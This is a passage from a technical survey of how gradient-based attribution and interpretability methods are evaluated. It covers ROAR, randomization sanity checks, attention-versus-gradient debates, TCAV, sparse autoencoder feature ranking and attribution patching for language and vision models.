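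Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original, and that deleting one of several redundant features may not affect accuracy. A drop in accuracy under ROAR is good evidence that the deleted pixels contained information about the class, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them.

#### Blurring the map

The amount of information lost when pixels are deleted may have little to do with the attribution method. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random deletion. The retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy with half the pixels deleted at scattered positions, but 28.2% with half of each picture deleted as a single random rectangle. Neither kind of deletion uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle gets a far better ROAR score because it lowers accuracy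 more. Scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour, while a rectangle can hide a bird's whole head.

Blurring an attribution map makes the deleted areas more like solid blocks. In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues applied two simple smoothing filters to the finished maps, without access to the network or the image. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three deletion levels, one filter improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. ROAD, a later benchmark designed to stop the shape of the deleted area from revealing the class, had the same weakness, and the filters improved the score in 76 and 78 comparisons.

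A filter whose only input is the map can't add information about the network, so these improvements don't mean that the maps became more faithful. Song and colleagues prove with a small example that the score can improve even when a filter removes all information about the network. Two features are independent coin flips, and the label is the first one. The original attribution marks whichever feature the model relies on. The filter replaces it with a map that always marks the first feature. Deleting the marked feature then always removes all information about the label, which gives the best possible ROAR score, even though the map is the same for every model.

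Blurriness may also account for some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' images. When Song and colleagues compared attribution methods without any added blurring, a measure of blurriness explained 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. They recommend reporting this measure alongside the ROAR score.

### Keeping words at random

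Retraining a large language model for every deletion level is impractical, so tests for language models try to make the deletion itself gentler. Two such measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each token's score as a probability. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and otherwise has it set to zero. For Soft-NC, the same token keeps its embedding only 20% of the time. Both measures then compare the model's next-token probabilities with those for the full text:

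$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is the change in those probabilities when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ is the change when they tend to be dropped, and $\Delta_0$ is the change when every embedding is zero. A high Soft-NS is supposed to mean that the high-scoring tokens are sufficient, and a high Soft-NC that they are necessary.

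*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that Soft-NS and Soft-NC favor methods that give every token a high score. A method that scores every token 0.9 doesn't rank the tokens, but it keeps 90% of the text for Soft-NS and deletes 90% of it for Soft-NC. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which lowers the expected number of kept words from 1.4 to 0.98 without changing their ranking. They repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

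The correction changes the ranking of methods considerably. These are results for film reviews with the language model Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Expected words kept | Original Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
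| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |

Value Zeroing removes each token's representation in turn and measures the effect. Huang and Chan introduce Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients at each attention layer. Random scores rank second on the original measure but last, by a small margin, at equal retention.

Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM had the highest π-Soft-NC on both models in the main comparison. On Llama the average was 0.919, against 0.887 for DeepLIFT. But this lead comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions, where scores were several times larger than on the others. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM comes fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention weights and DeepLIFT. Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the model needs more context than the top few words provide, or whether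 the methods put those words in the wrong order. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't remove the original problem with deletion, because text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike ordinary text.

### Comparing with random explanations

Random scores are useful as a comparison because they suffer from the same unnatural inputs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, built a statistical test around this idea. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measures how much of the prediction survives:

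$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. The test then does the same for 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The share of random sets that the attribution beats is its win rate. A win rate of 50% means that the attribution is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives 0.78 to "positive" for a short film review, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty input. The two words retain $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the review's increase over the empty input. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

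Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and a gradient method on seven language models and four English tasks, which makes 56 combinations. When they deleted the remaining tokens, 18 of the 56 had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Sixteen of the 18 had win rates between 40% and 50%, close to what a random ranking would get. The other two, at 39.1% and 29.5%, were clearly worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 explanations "anti-faithful", which is too strong a term for most of them.

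The test also depends on what happens to the tokens outside the top 20%. Basu and Chakraborty delete them, but also test replacing them with words from other examples in the dataset. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, replacement lowered the win rate of attention weights in Llama 3.2 from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient method stayed at about 83%, which reversed the ranking of the two methods. Such reversals were unusual. On short texts, the median difference between deletion and replacement was 1.7 percentage points for attention weights.

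When a third procedure replaced the other words with an unknown-word token, the win rate of attention in GPT-2 fell from 59.8% to 12.9% on a sentiment task. Basu and Chakraborty regard such inputs as degenerate for this kind of model. They recommend reporting results from both deletion and replacement, and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

Comparing against random deletions is an important improvement over a raw deletion score, which has no natural zero. But the comparison may not fully control for the effects of deletion itself, because a method that tends to select neighbouring words leaves more readable fragments than a random set does. The arrangement of deletions also matters in images, where removing a solid block obscures more of the picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

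### Randomizing the network

A randomization test damages the network instead of the input. The researcher computes a map for a trained network, destroys some of what the network has learned, and computes the map again. If the two maps are nearly the same, the method can't be explaining anything that was destroyed.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on a network's weights and on its training labels. For the weight test, they replaced the weights with random numbers one layer or block at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. For the label test, they trained one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of its training set. They compared the two networks' maps for the same test images.

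Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, failed. The maps from the two failing methods barely changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The results for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they used absolute values, the rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization stayed high, and a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomized several blocks of an image classifier. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

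Multiplying gradients by the input can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture are exactly zero, like the black background of a handwritten digit, and the rest are 1. Multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients gives two maps whose absolute values have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because both maps are zero in the same places. With the signs included, the correlation is about 0. So a recognizable digit in such a map is not evidence that the network has learned anything about digits.

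#### Replies to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the original tasks partly caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. We would therefore expect even a good method to produce similar maps for both networks.

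Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, maps from a random network marked both photographs, while maps from the trained network marked only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

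Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but its map may still stay the same when one explains a different class. Training on the paired photographs can make the lower layers respond less to the baboon, and even a method that ignores the upper layers could detect that change.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes randomizing a network's weights from the output downward. When only the upper layers are randomized, the neurons below them keep their original activations. If one of these neurons is ten times as active as another, it will usually still contribute more to the output, because the random weights above are equally likely to amplify either. A faithful attribution map of the randomized network should therefore resemble the original to some extent, so ranking methods by how much their maps change would penalize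 faithful methods.

The test can also pass a bad method. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would produce a completely different map for every network and get the best possible result. Researchers still use the test, sometimes to support claims that it can't establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change greatly after randomization, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the trained weights, but not that they correctly show what the model sees.

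### Grids with a known answer

To test whether a map is right, one needs a case where at least part of the answer is known. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, combined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asked each attribution method to explain one of the four classes. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for photograph $i$ is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside it:

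$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution in photograph } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1. If a method produces the same map for all four classes, its four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25, however sharp or smooth the map is. The test can therefore detect methods that ignore the class.

This test can penalize a faithful attribution because the network may use the wrong photograph. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph can raise the logit for the other breed. An attribution that correctly marks both dogs would then lose points.

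Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version called DiFull. It processes each photograph separately with its own classifier, so the other three can't affect the output and any attribution to them is certainly wrong. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

Grad-CAM failed in this way at its usual layer because its weight for each feature map applies to the whole grid, including the photograph that has no connection to the output. The gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull, but this is trivial because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Even guided backpropagation passes. DiFull can expose impossible attributions, but it can't show whether a method picked the right pixels inside the correct photograph.

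On the ordinary grids, the gradient methods did poorly at the input layer, where positive scores were nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it normally explains only the last part of the network. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them at the same late layer. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel-level methods therefore comes from the easier task.

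Smoothing the pixel-level maps also helped. On the VGG11 network, heavily smoothed Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM, even though Integrated Gradients was explaining the whole network. Unlike in ROAR, the shape of the map alone can't explain this improvement. The scores are signed, so smoothing lets scattered positive and negative values cancel and leaves the net evidence in each area. But the benefit for Gradient × Input disappeared on networks with batch normalization. This step recentres activations during training and, according to Rao and colleagues, effectively scrambles the signs of the contributions.

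### Training in a known answer

Researchers can also plant an answer through the training data. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. For the same picture, a correct attribution map should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation did this in the examples they show. The same idea applies to facts planted in language models.

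A shortcut test is a version of this in which the experimenter deliberately builds in a flaw. For example, the experimenter might put a small coloured square in the corner of every training photograph of a dog, so that the network learns to look for the square. The experimenter should first confirm that the network uses the shortcut, by adding the square to pictures of cats and checking that the dog logit rises. An attribution map that leaves the square unmarked counts against the method only if the network passes this check. The experimenter should also run the method on a network trained without the shortcut, because a method that marks every bright square, whether or not the network uses it, would pass the first test.

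A method can pass a shortcut test and still not help a person discover a shortcut nobody had told them about. The experimenter knows where to look and can measure how much attribution falls on the square. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network has to decide which of many highlighted areas are suspicious, and may reasonably conclude that the network recognizes dogs if the map also covers the dog. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when people interpret highlighted edges. Some shortcuts also have no location. If all the dog photographs were slightly blurred, the evidence would be spread over the entire picture, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would give an unsuspecting viewer little reason to think of blur. Researchers who run planted-answer tests should therefore report separately whether a method marks a known shortcut and whether people who don't know about the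 shortcut can find it.

### Agreement with people

A map that matches human judgement is called plausible, but it may not be faithful to the network. One common test of faithfulness compares the map with a box that people have drawn around the object. Rao and colleagues point out that this assumes the network uses only what is inside the box, but networks are known to use the surroundings too. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map marks the water and gets a poor score.

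Basu and Chakraborty compared the highest-scoring words in a text with the words that people chose as reasons for the answer. They tested three language models on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between agreement with people and the win rate against random words was between -0.04 and 0.04 for all three. On this task, then, the plausibility of an explanation didn't predict whether it would do well when the other words were removed. The win rate depends on how one removes those words, so the result would be more convincing if several measures of faithfulness agreed.

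### Small changes to the input

A final check is to change the input too little to affect the prediction and see whether the map stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two attacks from 2017, by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Kindermans and colleagues, which showed that people can manipulate attribution maps. The earlier function $\sin x + 0.01\sin 100x$ shows how this is possible. Its slope falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to almost exactly 0 at $x = 0.0314$, while the output changes by only about 0.03. Someone who wanted to hide a feature from a gradient map could look for such a point. With a fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients is stable in this example because completeness makes its only score equal the change in output from the baseline. With many features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so an attacker could still shift credit from one feature to another.

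A map can also change when nothing relevant about the network has. Suppose a network computes $2x$, and we add 5 to every input and adjust the bias so that the network computes $2x' - 10$ from the new input $x' = x + 5$. The outputs and gradient stay the same, but for $x = 1$, Gradient × Input with a baseline of zero rises from 2 to 12. Moving the baseline from 0 to 5 restores the original score. The error comes from keeping the baseline at 0 after the shift, when the value that means "absent" is 5.

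Stability isn't always desirable, though, because a faithful map has to change when the network's local behaviour changes sharply. A better test is to measure faithfulness again after the small change. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded the prompt for GPT-2 on the sentence task, the gradient method's win rate was 14.7% with one wording, 24.0% with another and 68.6% with a third. A result from a single prompt may therefore not hold with another wording, even for the same model and task.

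## Using gradients to test other interpretations

Many interpretations of neural networks don't use gradients. A researcher may highlight the words with the largest attention weights, find a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to stripes, or label a sparse autoencoder feature by reading the texts that activate it. These methods find information in the network, and people often take the result as evidence that the output depends on that information, which may not be true. A gradient can test whether it does, because it measures how the output responds when an activation changes.

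### Information that is present but unused

Suppose one layer of an image classifier has two activations. The first, $a_1$, is 1 if the picture contains stripes and 0 otherwise. The second, $a_2$, is 1 if the picture contains a horse-like shape and 0 otherwise. The later layers compute the zebra logit as $f = 3a_2$.

A researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier whose inputs are the network's activations, to tell striped fabric from plain fabric. The probe uses $a_1$ and is always right, so the network does represent stripes. The probe's direction is $v = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the logit is $(0, 3)$, so the derivative along the stripe direction is

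$$\nabla f \cdot v = 0 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 = 0$$

The zebra logit doesn't depend on stripes at all.

Ordinary photographs can hide this. If every photograph shows either a zebra or an empty field, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are always equal, and $a_1$ predicts the logit perfectly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use an example of the same form in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove more generally that if natural inputs never vary along some direction, records of activations and outputs can't determine the effect of a change along it. Here, $3a_1$ and $3a_2$ give the same logit for every photograph, so no number of photographs can show which one the network computes. The gradient can distinguish them because it comes from the network's own calculation.

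The derivative in this example is zero for every input because the function is linear. In a real network, a zero derivative at one input is weaker evidence, since the output may have saturated.

### Attention weights

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a map of them looks like an attribution. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether it works as one. They used models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the simplest case, the models compute

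$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A word's contribution therefore depends on its vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose "movie" has a weight of 0.6 and $\theta \cdot h$ is 0.1, while "waste" has a weight of 0.2 and $\theta \cdot h$ is −4. Attention ranks "movie" first, but the contributions are 0.06 and −0.8.

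For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and by a gradient score equal to the absolute value of Gradient × Input. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They also compared attention with the change in the prediction when they left out each word in turn. These are some of the average correlations:

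| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging model | Attention and leaving words out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Records of diabetes patients | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.37 means the two rankings put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order. Across all tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging model.

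The difference probably arises because the LSTM processes the whole text in both directions before the attention step. The vector at "waste" can then contain information from any other word, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to that word. In the averaging model, each vector depends on only one word.

Some of the agreement in the averaging model comes from how the gradient was computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so each word's score contains its attention weight as a factor. Holding the weights fixed also excludes any effect a word has by changing where the model attends. Removing words from the input includes that effect, and it gave similar results for the LSTM.

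#### The dispute over alternative weights

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models directly. For one film review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, so they argued that a map of the original weights can't be the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but disputed this second argument. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without requiring that a single model be able to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

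"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the tasks needed attention. On the baseball and hockey posts, a model that gave every position equal weight had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.934, compared with 0.942 for ordinary attention. This dataset had also produced the lowest correlations between attention weights and gradients. Because attention made little difference to accuracy on it, those correlations are weak evidence about whether attention explains models that do rely on it.

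Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked on film reviews, where the F1 score was 0.906 and the weights differed substantially from the original ones. But the new weights worked poorly in a simpler model that processed each word separately. That model scored 0.700 with them, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights.

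The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. The retrained model's matching predictions show that a similar model can reach the same answers with different weights. Neither result measures how much the original model's answer depends on a given word.

#### Deciding between the rankings

Low agreement with gradients doesn't prove that attention is wrong. Jain and Wallace themselves warn against treating gradient scores as ground truth, and a gradient can miss a word's effect because of saturation. Choosing between the attention and gradient rankings requires other evidence.

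Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in ranked order, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and counted how many they had to remove before the model changed its decision. A better ranking needs fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to those weights, using 16 models that mix information between words or sentences before the final attention step. In every one, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits the pattern in the correlations.

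The test somewhat favours gradients, because the gradient they used estimates the effect of changing an attention weight, which is the change they made. A test that removes words can give the opposite result. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the low-scoring words from short film reviews, attention beat random choices more often than gradients did in all seven language models.

In transformers, attention can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies instructions not to use a particular word, reports that the average share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Attention shows where a head can take information from, but the effect on the answer depends on the values the head moves and on the later layers.

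### Concept directions

Pixels and words are often too small a unit for the question someone has, such as whether a network uses stripes to recognize zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for such questions. It combines a probe with a derivative:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
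2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept direction $v$ has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along $v$, which is the dot product of $v$ and the gradient at that layer.
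5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The last step guards against meaningless directions, since even a random set of pictures produces one. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as comparing the scores of concept vectors with those of random vectors.

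The two-activation network shows why one run isn't enough. A small fitting error might make the stripe direction roughly $(1, 0.01)$ in one run and $(1, -0.01)$ in the next. The derivative is 0.03 for every zebra in the first run and −0.03 in the second, which gives TCAV scores of 1 and 0. If errors in both directions are equally common, the average score over many runs is about 0.5, and the test correctly detects no effect of stripes.

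*Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV counts signs because the scale of the derivatives isn't known in advance. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean a large effect. A concept that raises the logit very slightly for every zebra gets a higher score than one that raises it greatly for 60% of them and lowers it slightly for the rest.

#### A test with captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption named the wrong thing. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. Accuracy on cabs stayed high, so the networks were using the picture. Accuracy on cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions had been during training. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

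They also showed 50 people maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for two of the networks. People using the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. TCAV also uses gradients, so its advantage here comes from testing a named concept across a whole class instead of leaving people to judge from a few heatmaps.

#### Concepts that occur together

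Repeated runs remove random errors in the direction, but not systematic ones. If the striped examples are all zebras and the other pictures are all empty fields, the classifier can't separate stripes from horse shapes. In the two-activation network, its direction would be $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the derivative along it would be about 2.1. TCAV would give stripes a score of 1 in every run, although only the shape affects the logit.

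*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar objection by Goyal and colleagues, that TCAV finds concepts that correlate with a prediction but may not cause it. *Explaining Explainability* adds that concept vectors can be entangled with each other, depend on where the concept appears in the picture, and have different effects in different layers. In the zebra case, using striped fabric as the examples of stripes would help, because the stripes then appear without the animal. A direct check is to remove the stripes from pictures of zebras and see whether the zebra logit falls.

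### Labelled sparse autoencoder features

People usually label a sparse autoencoder feature from the inputs that activate it most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) distinguishes the tokens that activate a feature from the tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce. A label based on inputs describes only the first group.

A feature can be most active in one part of an image because of something in another part, since transformer layers move information between positions. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) takes a feature's activation as the target output and attributes it to parts of the image. In one image, a feature labelled "Despair" was most active on the floor in the background, but the method attributed its activation to spilled pills.

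Gradient × Input, applied to a feature's activation with a baseline of zero, estimates the feature's effect on the answer's logit. A feature with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 0.1, whereas one with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.5 scores 1. Ranking by activation alone would put the first feature on top, and it wouldn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the logit.

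Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared the two rankings by intervention. They took questions about short passages that the language model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and set the top-ranked features to zero at every token. These are the shares of answers that still matched exactly:

| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
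|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

Removing the lowest-ranked features left about 98% of answers unchanged with either ranking, so running the model through the autoencoder didn't cause the damage by itself. The gradient ranking had an advantage, because Shu and colleagues computed it for the answer they were measuring and kept only features that supported that answer.

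Finding influential features gave much less control over which answer the model gave instead. Shu and colleagues replaced the top 10 features with those from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases with the gradient ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking.

#### Predicting the direction of the effect

Guo and colleagues tested four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activations and outputs ranked one feature first, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. The gradient closely predicted both results.

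Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the gradient also did better than linear probes overall. Among features whose removal had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. Part of this gap comes from probes that read only the last token position. These probes predict no effect for a feature that is active only at earlier positions, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong.

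The gradient's predictions closely matched the effect of small changes to a feature, and usually had the right sign for changes as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation-based method from the "Turkish" example chose sets of features whose removal had a larger average effect than removing the sets chosen using the gradient.

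Activation alone can also be a good guide to influential features. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) ranked features by activation on factual prompts. Removing the most active feature from the residual stream after a feed-forward sublayer lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%. Some of the drop may come from reconstruction errors, because they replaced the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. They also didn't compare the activation ranking with a gradient ranking.

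How researchers rank features matters when they are looking for the cause of a fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier method at OpenAI that started with the features whose activations changed most during a problematic round of training. Such a feature may have changed without causing the bad answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing turned to attribution.

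### Written reasoning

The same distinction applies to the reasoning that language models often write out before they answer. Suppose a model is asked for $17 \times 3 + 4$ and writes that 17 times 3 is 51 and that adding 4 gives 55. The intermediate result, 51, is correct, but the model might have computed 55 directly from the question.

To test whether the answer depends on the written step, one could take the gradient of the logit for "55" with respect to the embedding of "51". A low score would suggest that it doesn't, but this is weak evidence. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the embedding, which doesn't turn "51" into another number. It also holds all the later text fixed, although a different intermediate result might have changed that text. A more direct test is to replace 51 with 61 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 65, the model used the written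 number. If the answer is still 55, the model may not have used the number, or it may have corrected the error.

### What to do when two measures disagree

When a gradient disagrees with another interpretation, researchers need an intervention to find out which one is wrong. The intervention has to match the claim. Setting an attention weight to zero tests the influence of that weight, while deleting the word tests the influence of the word, and the two tests can support different rankings. Removing a feature doesn't test whether its label is right, because a mislabelled feature can still have a large effect on the answer.

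## Estimating the effect of internal components

Activation patching is the standard way to measure how much an attention head or a neuron affects a language model's answer. It runs the model on one prompt but gives a single component the activation it had on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a contrasting prompt that does the same for Beijing. The procedure has four steps:

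1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the target output, such as the logit for "Spain" minus the logit for "China".
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored value from the Beijing prompt. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record how much the target output changed. If it fell from 4 to 1, the component's effect is −3.

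The contrasting prompt determines what the experiment can find. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a model does many things with any prompt. On the Barcelona prompt, for example, some components may detect that the next word should be a country. They do the same on the Beijing prompt, so their activations hardly differ and patching them has little effect. Large effects come from components that carry the difference between Barcelona and Beijing. A component may still be necessary for answering the question even if patching it has no effect.

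One can also patch in the other direction, from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run. The two directions differ as deletion and insertion do. If either of two heads is enough to supply "Spain", replacing one in the Barcelona run changes nothing, but copying either into the Beijing run raises the logit for "Spain". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique, but Nanda's own write-up uses "causal tracing" only for copying activations that support the answer into the contrasting run, and "resample ablation" only for the reverse.

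The forum version of *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the difference between two logits as the target output. Most patching effects add up in logits, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

Every patch requires a separate run of the model, so the number of runs grows with the number of components. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate component. By that count, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion components for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would multiply the number of runs by 100.

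### One backward pass for all components

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces these runs with a gradient. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the prompt being studied and $a + \delta$ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let $M(a)$ be the target output as a function of this one activation. Activation patching measures the true effect,

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

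If $M$ is close to a straight line between the two points, then $M(a+\delta) \approx M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$. Subtracting $M(a)$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

A head's activation is a vector, so the estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the change in activation. If the gradient is $(2, 0.5)$ and the change is $(0.5, -1)$, the estimated effect is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

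This estimate is Gradient × Input applied inside the network, with the component in place of a pixel and its activation on the contrasting prompt as the baseline. Only the sign differs, because Gradient × Input measures the change from the baseline to the actual value, and this patch replaces the actual value with the baseline.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to compute $\delta$ for every component and one backward pass to compute every gradient. Together, these take about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster in this case.

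The estimates are also easy to combine, since the score of an attention sublayer is the sum of its heads' scores. But like scores for single input features, they can't capture interactions.

Nanda compared the estimates with activation patching on GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary". The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and most layers, but poor for the first feed-forward sublayer and for the residual stream as a whole.

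Layer normalization explains part of this pattern, because it removes from the gradient estimate the part of a patch that points along the residual stream. A single head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the stream, so little of its estimated effect is lost, whereas a patch of the whole stream can lose much of its estimated effect. Nanda suggests holding the normalization divisor constant, as AttnLRP, RelP and GIM do.

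### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

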